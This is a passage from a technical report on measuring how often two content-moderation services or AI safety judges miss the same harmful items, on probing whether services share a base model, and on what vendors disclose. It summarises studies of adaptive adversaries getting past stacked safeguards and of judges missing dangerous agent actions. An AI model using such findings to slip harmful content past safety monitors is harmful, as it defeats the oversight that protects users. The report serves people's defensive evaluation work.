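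2. Label the items against the deployer's written policy, without using either service and without showing labellers what the services returned. A language model can do the bulk of this work. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system at Pinterest in which a model labels samples every day, after passing a comparison with the majority vote of three human labels. The model should come from neither vendor, and people should check its work.

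3. Map both vendors' categories onto the policy. For each kind of harm, write down which flags from each service count as a catch. What production does is the best guide: if it blocks a scam because a service mistook it for hate speech, that is a catch. Harms that neither product covers stay in the test, since they still reach users, but they deserve their own row in the results. One row may have to stay empty. OpenAI tells customers never to submit known child sexual abuse material and not to send suspected material to its general moderation model.

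4. Fix the thresholds at the settings in use, and decide in advance how to count errors, time-outs and items that go to a human. Keep the raw scores, so that it is possible to recalculate the result for other thresholds. A deployer who picks the threshold with the fewest joint misses needs a fresh sample to test it.

5. Send identical inputs to both services on the same days, with as much of the conversation as they get in production. Send a few hundred items twice. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives 5% as a typical rate at which Claude and Gemini models, used as safety judges, change their verdict on a repeat call. Hosted services may be steadier, but the deployer should find out.

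6. Log the date, the settings, the version requested and, if the service reports it, the version that answered, for every call.

7. Report how many harmful items both services missed, only A missed, only B missed and neither missed, for the whole sample and for each category and language. Give each joint miss rate an exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution and stays valid when counts are close to zero.

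In the example of services A and B, 46 joint misses among 1,000 harmful items give a 95% interval of 3.4% to 6.1% for the joint miss rate. The rate would be 1% if the services failed independently, so the deployer can reject independence without further testing. Estimates for each category and language are much less precise. If the 1,000 items divide evenly among five categories and four languages, each combination has 50 items, and one with no joint misses could still have a joint miss rate as high as 5.8%. A table this fine can reveal a language in which the pair fails badly, but it can't show that the joint miss rate is low in the other languages.

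### How many harmful items?

Suppose each service misses 10% of harmful items. Independence then predicts a joint miss rate of 1%, and the deployer wants to rule out a rate of 2%. It can do so if the upper 95% confidence limit (one-sided, since only a high rate is a problem) falls below 2%. With 1,000 harmful items, that requires 12 or fewer joint misses. If the services fail independently, the deployer will see 12 or fewer about 79% of the time. This probability is the test's *power*, and the usual target is 80%.

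For other miss rates, with $J_0 = p_1 p_2$ for the predicted joint rate and $J_1 = 2p_1p_2$ for the rate to rule out, the standard approximation is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.645\sqrt{J_1(1-J_1)} + 0.842\sqrt{J_0(1-J_0)}\right)^2}{(J_1-J_0)^2}$$

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to 95% confidence and 80% power. When the rates are small, the formula gives about $10/(p_1p_2)$ harmful items, enough for the deployer to expect about ten joint misses. The last two columns below show how many randomly drawn messages someone has to label to find the required number of harmful items.

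| Each service misses | Joint rate if independent | Harmful items needed | Messages, if 3% are harmful | Messages, if 0.1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 230 | 7,700 | 230,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 1,000 | 33,000 | 1 million |
| 5% | 0.25% | 4,000 | 130,000 | 4 million |
| 2% | 0.04% | 25,000 | 830,000 | 25 million |
| 1% | 0.01% | 100,000 | 3.3 million | 100 million |

These figures are optimistic for two reasons. They treat the predicted rate as known, but the deployer has to estimate it from the same sample. With 1,000 items, the predicted 1% could be off by about a quarter of its value in either direction, so it is better to fix the ceiling (here 2%) before the test than to recalculate it afterwards. The 80% power also assumes that the services are exactly independent. A φ of 0.05 raises the joint rate to 1.45% and cuts the chance of passing with 1,000 items to about 30%.

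Refuting independence takes far fewer examples than demonstrating it. With 200 harmful items and the same 10% miss rates, the deployer should expect 2 joint misses if the services are independent and about 9 if φ is 0.4. Independent services would produce 9 or more in fewer than one in a thousand tests. Since general-purpose models from different vendors have a φ of around 0.4, a 200-item pilot will probably be enough to refute independence for most pairs.

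The larger sample is still useful because the pilot gives only a rough estimate of the share of A's misses that B catches. If A misses 20 of the 200 items and B catches 11 of those, the true share could be from 32% to 77%. In the full example, where B catches 54 of A's 100 misses, the range is 44% to 64%.

Most public test sets are too small to test for joint misses. *Safety-Flag* has the right design. It tests every model on the same items, uses fixed rules to convert seven benchmarks' labels into a single decision to flag or not, and publishes item-by-item results, so anyone could count the joint misses. But each benchmark contributes only about 100 harmful items, and zero joint misses among 100 would still be compatible with a joint miss rate of 3%.

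### Finding enough harmful content

The share of harmful traffic varies a lot, and most published figures are flagging rates, which are only a rough guide to harm. OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged 2.9% of user messages in *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of shared chatbot conversations, and 6.05% in *WildChat* (2024), a collection of ChatGPT logs. Particular harms can be far rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes conversations that raise safety concerns such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as "extremely rare", and warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers.

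A big platform has enough traffic to collect the sample in any row of the table, but is limited by the cost of labeling it. A small platform may not have enough traffic. At 5,000 messages a day, of which 0.1% are harmful, collecting 1,000 harmful items takes 200 days, and collecting 25,000 takes almost 14 years.

Dobi and colleagues reduce the number of items that need labelling by drawing risky content more often. A classifier gives each item a risk score, and the chance of drawing an item rises with its score and with how many people saw it. A small constant keeps every item's chance above zero. Each drawn item counts in inverse proportion to its chance of being drawn, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the risk scores are poor. At Pinterest, this raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

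The method would probably save less in a joint-miss test. Suppose the sampler takes one in ten of the high-scoring messages and one in a thousand of the rest. Joint misses with low scores will rarely turn up, but each one that does will count as a thousand messages, so the whole estimate may depend on two or three items. The services' own scores would be the worst choice of risk score, because both services score every joint miss below their thresholds. A third classifier or a record of user complaints helps to the extent that it picks out harm that both services miss. Weighted samples also need a different confidence interval from the exact one. Dobi and colleagues calculate theirs from a variance formula for such samples and check it by repeatedly resampling the day's draws.

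### Wrong labels

Some items labelled harmful will be harmless, and two good services will both pass them. The test then counts two correct decisions as a joint miss. If a fraction $c$ of the "harmful" labels are wrong in this way, and $J$ is the true joint miss rate, the deployer will measure

$$J_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)J + c$$

With a true joint rate of 1% and 1% of labels wrong, the measured rate is 1.99%, so two independent services appear to fail together about twice as often as they do. The relative error is much larger for better services. If each misses 2%, the true joint rate is 0.04%, and the same 1% of wrong labels raises the measured rate to 1.04%, which is 26 times the true rate. A test with 25,000 items would then contain about 10 real joint misses and 250 labelling mistakes.

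A label error rate of 1% would be good by current standards. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people relabel 1,275 prompts from a public safety dataset, and the new labels matched the old ones for only 72% of them. The team had chosen prompts on which a classifier was unsure, so agreement should be much higher for ordinary content. But services are most likely to miss borderline items, so labelling mistakes will tend to collect among the apparent joint misses. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces a new guard model, attributes a substantial share of that model's apparent errors to ambiguous or wrong labels in the benchmarks. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives examples from BeaverTails, another public dataset, of harmless requests labelled unsafe because they touch on a sensitive topic. Both teams were defending their own systems, so they had an interest in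 blaming the labels.

Labelling errors distort the measured joint miss rate more when harms are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of content violates a policy, a labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content will be wrong about roughly half of the items it labels as violations. If both services correctly passed those harmless items, the measured joint miss rate would be at least about 50%, whatever the true rate was.

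The apparent joint misses are few enough to check by hand. A test of 1,000 harmful items may produce 20 to 50 of them, and several people can each review them all in an afternoon. The reviewers should see them mixed with items that the services caught, without being told which are which. Otherwise they may guess that they are looking for labeling mistakes and dismiss too many real misses as harmless.

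Labellers also make the opposite mistake of overlooking harmful items, which then never enter the test. This mistake is harder to correct. If the labeller overlooks the same subtle items that both services miss, the measured joint miss rate is too low. Suppose a labeller in the example overlooks 23 of the 46 joint misses and nothing else. The deployer then counts 23 joint misses among 977 items, or 2.4% instead of 4.6%. A language model used as the labeller is likely to make this mistake, because models from different vendors often err on the same inputs. A larger sample doesn't correct the error. The deployer can only have people read a random share of the items the model labelled harmless, and when harms are rare, they must read many items to find any that the model missed.

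### Test sets that favour a service

Using either service to define "harmful" invalidates the test. In WildChat, OpenAI's endpoint flagged 6.05% of user messages, an open-source classifier called Detoxify flagged 8.12%, and at least one of the two flagged 10.46%. Suppose a deployer tested the same two tools on that 10.46%, treating those messages as the harmful items. OpenAI's endpoint would appear to miss 42% and Detoxify 22%, but there would be no joint misses, because the test includes only items that at least one tool flagged. φ would be −0.46, which would make the pair look much better than two independent tools.

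Public benchmarks have a subtler version of this problem, because a vendor may have trained its service on them. In *Watching the Watchers* (2024), an earlier and smaller audit than *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer found that Amazon's service did far better overall than its rivals on a public dataset from Jigsaw, and far better than it did on ToxiGen. They concluded that Amazon had probably trained on the Jigsaw data. They inferred this from one score, and Jigsaw's comments may be easier to classify because they are more explicit. But a deployer can't rule out that a service was trained on the test data, and if either was, the joint miss count will be too low.

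Fresh traffic avoids most of this if the deployer hasn't already sent it to a vendor that trains on customer data. A shared set of secret test items would help smaller companies. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a programme that tests models on unseen data, but it begins with large vision-language models rather than moderation services.

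### "No correlation detected" and "independence established"

Suppose a deployer tests 100 harmful items, each service misses 10, and both miss 2. A standard significance test finds no correlation. But the 95% interval for the joint miss rate runs from 0.2% to 7%, so the result is consistent with both independence and a correlation (φ) of 0.6. Small tests nearly always end this way, so treating the absence of a significant correlation as proof of independence would make independence easier to claim with less data.

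*Equivalence testing* starts by presuming that the departure from independence is larger than a tolerable limit, which the tester sets beforehand. The tester claims equivalence only if the data rule out a departure larger than that limit. The calculation with 1,000 items and a 2% ceiling is a one-sided test of this kind.

Yang tried an equivalence test on the rule layer's pairings with the four AI judges, which had looked close to independent. The test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that one layer misses an action the other missed, divided by the odds that it misses an action the other caught. The ratio is 1 under independence and about 13 for services A and B. Yang registered a tolerance range of 0.5 to 2 before computing any equivalence statistic, but after seeing the correlations in an earlier round of data.

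None of the four pairs passed the test. Three could not have passed with only 560 dangerous actions, even if the odds ratio had been exactly 1. The fourth pair, the rules and Claude Sonnet, had a 90% interval of 0.36 to 1.35, which extends below the lower limit. When Yang counted requests for human review as misses, that interval moved just inside the limits, but the pair still failed after a correction for testing four pairs.

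Yang had also registered a looser criterion, a φ between −0.3 and 0.3, which all four pairs met. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, two judges with an odds ratio of 8.5, met it too. Yang had specified in advance that a criterion would not count if such an obviously correlated pair could meet it. Few deployers would want that tolerance anyway, since at 10% miss rates it allows almost four times as many joint misses as independence predicts.

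A deployer has an easier task than Yang because it has no reason to object to an odds ratio below 1, which means fewer joint misses than independence predicts. If only the upper limit matters, the rules paired with Claude Sonnet or Claude Opus would have passed, at least before correcting for the number of pairs. A deployer should register the one-sided test and state the result as a ceiling on the joint miss rate, such as "below 2%, with 95% confidence". Data can support that claim, and it is more useful than a claim of independence.

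A deployer should also decide in advance whether to count "send to a human" as a catch. Besides changing the miss counts, this choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and counting human review as a catch favoured GPT-5.5 each time. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate judge in the study under that rule but ordinary under the other. Changing the rule also removed half of the apparent benefit of adding a judge from a second vendor. A deployer that can't be sure its moderators review items in time should report results under both rules.

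### Three things a test might measure

The joint miss rate is how often both services fail on the same input. In their August 2026 study, Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish this from whether both services can fail on the same kind of harm, perhaps on different inputs, and from what gets through the whole system. None of these three measures can substitute for another. If one red team gets self-harm content past service A and another gets different self-harm content past service B, the deployer has learned that both services are vulnerable to that kind of harm, but it has not found a joint miss.

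Alotaibi and Ahmed's main result concerns failures on the same kind of harm. They tested seven safeguards around an open-weight chat model against an adversary that adapted to each one. Excluding the one strong safeguard, which blocked nearly everything, φ between pairs was 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the adversary against the model with no safeguard had a φ of 0.62 with each other, and no pair of safeguards exceeded that baseline by an amount the experiment could distinguish from noise. Much of the correlation came from some harms being easier to elicit from the model than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed add that the safeguards are not independent, but their experiment can't attribute the correlation to any particular pairing.

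Two of the safeguards had a φ of 1 on identical inputs because both had blocked none of the 800 prompts, so the outcome depended only on the chat model behind them. A deployer would make the same mistake by counting harmful answers that reached users instead of harmful items that the services failed to flag, because the chatbot's own refusals would make the two services look alike.

When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran six safeguards together, 57% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with the 47% predicted from separate measurements. With all seven safeguards, 83% of harmless requests got no answer, compared with a predicted 60%. Some of those safeguards change the prompt or the model's behaviour, which changes the input to the others. Two hosted services that receive the same unaltered text should interact much less, but masking, truncation and time-outs can still make the combined results differ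 from the prediction. A deployer should also send a few hundred of the test items through the live pipeline to check that it blocks what the separate results predict.

### When a result expires

OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its endpoint's model, so a measured joint miss rate will eventually go out of date. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) found that a similar change, the retraining of Perspective API, had shifted scores enough to alter the conclusions of studies that compared language models by toxicity.

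A deployer who requests a particular model version may get answers from another. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but an older version, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of them at least in part. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was a log field that recorded which model had responded. The older model judged 79% of the dangerous actions in one set and 32% in another, so without the log, Yang could have mistaken a difference between models for a difference between kinds of content. These were general-purpose models reached through a coding tool, and a hosted moderation service may not report its version at all.

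Miss rates can change a lot between versions of a model. In Yang's data, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21, although Yang also collected their verdicts differently. When Yang repeated the study with older versions, φ between judges stayed in much the same range. φ may therefore be more stable across versions than miss rates are, but the joint miss rate depends on both.

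The traffic also changes. *DriftGuard* (2026) tracked a set of online comments over time and found that the overall mix looked stable. But the share containing attacks on people's identity rose by about 3 percentage points, and the classifier became more likely to miss toxic comments. A deployer that watches only overall traffic statistics could overlook such a shift.

A deployer can cheaply resend a fixed set of items every week, whereas repeating the full test that often would be too expensive. The sample-size formula in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* gives 185 items to detect a rise in the share of changed verdicts from a normal 5% to 10%, and 477 to detect a rise to 8%. The set should include the items that A missed and B caught (54 in the example), because catching them is all that the second service contributes. If B starts missing them, or if either vendor announces a new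 model, the deployer needs a new joint-miss test. A fixed set can't reveal new kinds of harmful content, so it also makes sense to draw a fresh random sample every few months, though nobody seems to have measured how quickly φ between two hosted services goes out of date.

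## Can queries alone show that two services share a model or training data?

Queries can show that two services run the same engine, and sometimes suggest that they share a base model, but they can't show that two services have nothing in common. The best-tested methods for detecting shared lineage from a service's answers need a service that writes text, but hosted moderation services return only flags and scores. Researchers have developed fingerprinting methods for classifiers, but mainly on image models, where a shared mistake is much stronger evidence of shared lineage than it is in moderation.

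Even after a deployer has run a joint-miss test, the services' lineage matters, especially where the test is weakest. For a language with only 50 test items, the joint miss rate is nearly unknown, and a common base model would be a reason to expect a high rate. It would also be a reason to worry that content crafted to get past one service will get past the other.

### Probes that need text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether an API really serves the model it advertises. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a reference copy of the model, and collects about ten completions per prompt from each. For any two completions $y$ and $y'$ of the same prompt, $k(y, y')$ is the number of positions at which they match. If both systems run the same model, completions from different systems should match as often as completions from the same system. The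 test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures the shortfall:

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y_Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

Here $P$ is the reference and $Q$ is the API. With 25 prompts, the test takes about 250 completions each from $P$ and $Q$. In simulations, it detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model with a median power of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues also tried it on 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

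Two services can share a base model without being identical, so a detected difference doesn't show separate lineage. The MMD test could usually tell a Llama model from its own fine-tuned copy after only 42 training steps, and turning a language model into a guard model probably changes it far more. The size of the difference is not a reliable guide either. Models from one family usually had similar outputs, but Perplexity's endpoint for Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also found large distances between instances of the same model. In its tests on smaller models, the power to detect compressed copies was usually close to 5%, no better than chance.

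*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one API call for each of 100 prompts. The tester also draws 100 answers per prompt from a local copy of the reference model and scores every answer by how unlikely its words are under that model. If the API runs the same model, its answer to each prompt is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 local answers. A standard test then checks whether the ranks from the 100 prompts are spread evenly.

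Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that swap in another model for some share of the queries, and averaged the test's detection rate over all possible shares. The average was 39% to 64% for 4-bit compressed versions of three models, 5% to 13% for 8-bit versions, and 86% to 90% for hidden jailbreak instructions. The test was also less sensitive to formatting than the MMD test. One provider's API dropped the space at the start of each answer, and the MMD test reported a difference every time until the team put the space back. The tester must be able to run the reference model, so this method can compare a service with an open model but not with another closed service.

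*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that is closer to what a deployer needs, because it often still works after fine-tuning. Language models memorize examples from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. A developer who recorded the training order can therefore measure the probability a suspect model assigns to each example, and compute the rank correlation between that probability and the example's place in the order. If the developer shuffled the data at random and the suspect model is unrelated, any correlation is due to chance, whatever the data contain. This gives an exact p-value, which the other probes for derived models generally lack.

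Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, and the p-value was at most about $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many queries. The researchers estimate that 64 million tokens are typically enough for a p-value below 0.001, which would have cost about $179 on GPT-4.1 mini in May 2025. The test can also work when the API returns only text, by estimating the probabilities from sampled words.

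The same probe revealed an error in a widely used model's documentation. EleutherAI's pythia-2.8b-deduped was described as trained on a dataset with the duplicates removed, but its answers correlated with the training order of the version that still had them (p ≈ $10^{-60}$). A vendor could make the same kind of mistake about its own product in good faith.

A deployer can't run this probe alone, because only the developer has the training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The probe detects a shared training run rather than shared data. A second Pythia model, trained separately on nearly the same data in another order, showed almost no correlation. Heavy fine-tuning can also hide a shared run. The three fine-tuned models with the weakest results had all become much worse at predicting the original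 training text, and the same might be true of a guard model trained to produce only verdicts.

An older method, *dataset inference*, tests for shared data directly. The owner of a dataset checks whether a suspect model does better on that dataset than on similar examples the owner held back. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that this works only if the held-back examples stay private. A deployer could try something similar by comparing a service's accuracy on a public hate speech dataset with its accuracy on newly written posts of the same kind. However, the new posts would have to be equally hard, and writing 1,000 such posts is not easy.

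The newest fingerprinting methods need very few queries. *One Sequence Is Enough* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) asked 51 models to write 294 integers between 1 and 355 on instinct, then trained a classifier on which numbers each model favoured and in what order. The classifier identified the right model 92.72% of the time from a single answer and 97.12% of the time from four. With four answers it always identified the right developer. But it can only choose among those 51 models, so it would misidentify any other model as one of them. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) avoids that problem by testing whether one particular model wrote a text, with a limit on the false-positive rate. Both methods need text written by the model, though, and a moderation service given the integer prompt would return only low scores for categories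 such as hate and violence.

### When a service returns only scores

Comparing scores is enough to detect a resold engine, such as the UiPath guardrail that runs on Azure AI Content Safety. The deployer sends a few hundred varied items to both services and ranks the items by each service's score. If the two rankings are almost identical, the services very probably use the same classifier, perhaps with a different scale or threshold. Two separately built classifiers would rank many of the borderline items differently. This check costs almost nothing, so anyone buying a second service should run it first.

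A shared base model is harder to recognise after each vendor has fine-tuned it. The closest research is on image classifiers and usually aims to detect stolen models. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) showed in *FBI* that ordinary photographs and the labels a classifier gives them can be enough to identify the model it came from. They took 35 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 categories, and made over 1,000 variants by compressing them, retraining them slightly or altering their inputs. When the tester already had the model behind an API, the test never needed more than three queries to confirm or reject a guess about which of the 35 it came from.

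For variants that the tester doesn't have, Maho and colleagues measure how much one model's answers reveal about the other's:

$$D = 1 - \frac{I(Z, Y)}{\min(H(Z), H(Y))}$$

$I$ is the mutual information between the two models' answers, and $H$ is the entropy, or unpredictability, of each model's answers. $D$ is 0 if one model's answers fully determine the other's and 1 if the answers are unrelated. All 35 original models learned from the same dataset, and the method still told them apart. The method can therefore help detect a shared model, but not shared training data.

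Simpler methods may do as well. In *Queries, Representation & Detection*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) pick inputs that the first model gets wrong and check whether the second gives the same wrong answer. On their image benchmarks, this matched or beat the best of the more complicated fingerprints. With 1,000 categories to choose from, two unrelated models will rarely make the same unlikely mistake, such as labelling a spaniel as a particular piece of furniture.

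Moderation flags have only two values, so this advantage disappears, and Godinot and colleagues' check becomes the share of A's misses that B also misses. In the running example, that share is 46% for services A and B. In the earlier calculation with easy and hard items, two unrelated services shared about 68% of their misses. A tester who took a majority vote over many such items would report that one service was a copy of the other, and more queries would make this wrong result more certain.

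Maho and colleagues' distance has the same problem. When an API returns a single label, their method uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. For A and B this gives $D$ = 0.84, which suggests some relationship. But $D$ comes from the same table of joint misses, and the method assumes that unrelated models give statistically independent answers, which is unlikely when some inputs are harder than others. With flags alone, neither fingerprint adds anything to the joint-miss test.

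Scores contain more information. *Are You Stealing My Model?* (2022) introduced sample correlation, which compares how two models relate inputs to one another. For $n$ inputs, the tester calculates how similar a model's outputs are for every pair of inputs, which gives an $n \times n$ matrix $C$ for each model. *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (2024) applies the method to face recognition, with this distance between the models:

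$$\text{distance} = \frac{\lVert C_A - C_B \rVert_1}{n^2}$$

The distance is the average absolute difference between the two matrices, and a distance below a chosen threshold counts as a match. In principle the method suits moderation services well, because two services don't need to have the same categories. OpenAI's 13 scores and Mistral's 11 would both give an $n \times n$ matrix.

*Peering Behind the Shield* (2025) is closer to moderation. It tries to determine whether a particular guard model or a customised version of it is screening an AI agent's inputs or outputs. A deployer could adapt the idea by testing both services against the same list of open guard models. If both matched the same model, they would probably share it. But this test would miss any shared base model not on the list, including every closed one.

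### Comparing with pairs of known lineage

A deployer that sees only scores could compare its own pair of services with *reference pairs*, whose lineage it knows. The design below is illustrative and untested.

The deployer first collects perhaps 400 harmless but odd inputs, such as recipes full of violent verbs, chess commentary, lists of chemicals and badly translated poems. Their scores should vary for reasons that have little to do with real harm. Maho and colleagues explain that all models agree on inputs that are too easy, which can make unrelated models look related, and give nearly random answers on inputs that are too hard, which can hide a real relationship.

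The deployer next needs reference pairs, some related and some unrelated. *CorrectGuard* (2026) uses three open guard models as stand-ins for closed ones: Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, Qwen3Guard 8B and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. They come from different developers, so they are reasonable candidates for unrelated pairs. For related pairs, the deployer can fine-tune one open base model twice, with labels from different sources, and fine-tune two different base models with the same labels. Making these related pairs takes some work, but the deployer knows their lineage for certain.

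The deployer then computes the rank correlation between the two sets of scores for each pair. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Pair | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|
| Same base model, different labels | 0.58 to 0.71 |
| Different base models, same labels | 0.49 to 0.66 |
| Neither in common | 0.31 to 0.52 |

If services A and B had a correlation of 0.64, they would be more alike than any unrelated pair, but the deployer couldn't tell whether they shared a base model or labels. A correlation of 0.50 could occur whether the services were unrelated or shared labels.

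Three unrelated pairs are too few. If A and B were also unrelated, they would have a one in four chance of being the most alike of the four pairs. Getting that chance down to 5% takes 19 unrelated pairs. Seven unrelated guard models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be. Godinot and colleagues note that fingerprinting in general has no theoretical guarantee about false alarms, which makes comparison with unrelated pairs essential.

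### How unrelated services can match

Even with enough reference pairs, similar policies can produce a false match. Suppose 100 of the 400 harmless inputs mention weapons, and both vendors are cautious about them. Each service flags 40% of those inputs and 2% of the rest, and the two are independent within each group. Both services will flag about 16 of the same inputs, compared with about 5 if they were independent across all 400, and φ between their flags is 0.27. If the reference guards have no special rule about weapons, unrelated pairs of them could have a φ near zero, and A and B would look related.

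The deployer can reduce this problem by comparing inputs only within a topic. In the example, φ would fall to zero in both groups. But the deployer can't adjust for a rule it hasn't thought of. Inputs that are hard for every classifier cause the same problem. For instance, "kill the process" in a programming question might raise every classifier's violence score.

Kuditipudi and colleagues found a false match when they tested an earlier method that compares models by the similarity of their outputs. Pythia-1.4b had a similarity of 0.798 with a separately trained twin and 0.771 with one of its own fine-tuned versions. The earlier method would have classified the twin as a derived model, with a p-value of about $10^{-5}$. But the twins were trained on nearly the same data, so a deployer looking for any shared lineage would have been right to worry.

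### Why a match is stronger evidence than no match

A strong match that survives these checks is good evidence of shared lineage. The absence of a match is much weaker evidence of separate lineage, because ordinary product work can hide the resemblance. A vendor may fine-tune the base model heavily, combine it with a second classifier or put a keyword filter in front of it. If the service returns only flags, a different threshold can also hide the resemblance.

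Suppose a deployer starts with a 30% suspicion that its two vendors share a base model, and that the probe detects 60% of shared base models and wrongly reports 5% of unrelated pairs. A match raises the probability to 84%, and no match lowers it to 15%. If fine-tuning cuts the detection rate to 20%, no match lowers the probability only to 27%, so the deployer learns almost nothing. Nobody can supply the detection rate. Maho and colleagues describe controlling the false-negative rate as an illusion, because there is no theoretical limit to how much a variant's answers can differ from the original's, even if both models are accurate.

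Shared labels are even harder to detect. If two vendors buy correct labels from the same firm, their services will agree on the right answers, as any two good services would. If the firm has an odd habit, such as treating every quoted slur as harmless, both services may learn it, but services from two vendors with the same written policy would also behave alike. The labelling firm could plant a few strange labels and check later whether a service reproduces them. The deployer can't do this, and may have to ask the vendors where their labels came from.

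### Permission to probe

Before probing anything, a deployer should read both contracts for clauses on reverse engineering, automated queries and benchmarking, including whether customers may publish results. A joint-miss test is fairly close to ordinary use, since the deployer sends its own content and counts the flags. A lineage probe is riskier because the deployer is trying to learn how the product was built, which a vendor could call reverse engineering. Written permission would settle the matter, but asking for it would also warn the vendor, and Zhu and colleagues worry about providers that recognise test queries and answer them with a different model. That risk seems small for a deployer who is paying for the service and asking openly.

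Contract terms occasionally help the deployer. As Kuditipudi and colleagues note, Meta requires products that use its Llama 3 models to carry the words "Built with Meta Llama 3". If both vendors display that notice for their moderation services, the deployer has evidence that both use Llama 3 models, which is more than it could learn from most probes.

Outside researchers risk more than customers do, since a vendor can close their accounts or threaten to sue. Some have proposed a legal safe harbour, in which companies promise not to punish people who test AI systems in good faith and follow agreed rules. A promise limited to finding safety flaws might not protect researchers who probe for shared lineage. To cover that work, it would have to name shared lineage as a legitimate subject of safety research and allow researchers to publish what they find about pairs of services.

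## What do vendors disclose, and what would they have to disclose?

A deployer can't rule out shared lineage by querying the services, so it has to ask the vendors how they were built. The main public documents of five large vendors don't disclose enough to support a claim of separate lineage. OpenAI names the base model behind its service, Google and Mistral have each named one for at least one version, and Microsoft and AWS name none. None of the five identifies its teacher models or the firms that labelled its data. EU and California law requires little more, because the duties to describe training data apply to general-purpose or generative models, and a classifier that returns only scores is probably neither. A deployer who needs the information will usually have to get it by contract.

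### Seven questions for five vendors

To judge whether two services share a lineage, a deployer needs to know each service's base model, any other models that wrote or labelled its training examples, its datasets, the source of its labels, and whether it runs partly on another company's engine. The deployer also needs to know which test sets each vendor used to choose versions and thresholds, and whether the vendor tells customers about changes in advance. Test sets matter because two services tuned on the same benchmark both improve on the content it covers, and neither is penalised for missing content it omits.

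OpenAI discloses the most. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) names GPT-4o as the base model. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), added in June 2026, lists the public internet, partners, users and human trainers as broad sources of training data. OpenAI combined de-identified real-world data with expert annotation and synthetic examples, but it names no training dataset, labelling firm or model that generated the synthetic text. For details of the annotation, it refers developers partly to a paper from August 2022, almost two years before GPT-4o came out. It does name several public test sets, including TweetEval and Jigsaw's toxic comments.

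Microsoft explains its categories, severity levels and limitations at length in the Transparency Note, but not how it built the classifiers. Elsewhere it calls them "neural multiclass classification models", which would describe most text classifiers of the past decade. More usefully, Microsoft discloses that it does not train its content filter on customers' prompts or completions without their consent. The Transparency Note also seems to be out of date, since it limits each text to 1,000 characters, while the service's overview page allows 10,000. On that page, Microsoft promises 90 days before it retires an old version of the API, but the promise doesn't mention changes to the model behind a version.

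AWS's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* covers all the company's generative AI services and names no moderation service. It states that AWS may train on licensed, proprietary, synthetic, open-source and public data, and that people or machines may label the data. The services may run on Amazon's models or other companies' models, and AWS may use several and pick the best for each task. If the disclosure covers Bedrock Guardrails, it is consistent with Guardrails running on almost any model, including one that the deployer's second vendor also uses.

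Gülen (2024) reported in *Mistral launches customizable content moderation API* that Mistral's first moderation API was a fine-tuned Ministral 8B. For its successor, Mistral Moderation 2, Mistral (2026) lists the context window and the price (free), but no base model. The Google entries below come from the 2024 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, who also compared the documentation of the five services they tested.

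| Question | OpenAI | Microsoft | AWS | Google (text classifier, 2024) | Mistral (hosted service) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-4o | Not named | Not named | PaLM 2 | Ministral 8B in 2024; current one not named |
| Teacher models | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Datasets | Broad types | Not named | Broad types | Not named | Not named |
| Label sources | "Expert annotation" | Not named | People or machines | Not named | Not named |
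| Another company's engine? | No, own model | Not stated | Possibly | No, own model | No, own model in 2024 |
| Test sets | Several named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Internal set |
| Notice of changes | Expects upgrades; no notice period | 90 days, for API versions | None stated | Not checked | Expects upgrades; no notice period |

Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective API had the fullest documentation of the five services they tested, and only its developer discussed where the training data came from. They checked older Amazon and Microsoft products, so their findings aren't directly comparable with the table. OpenAI has become more open since then. A month after their tests ended, it announced that its moderation model was based on GPT-4o.

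### What a fuller answer looks like

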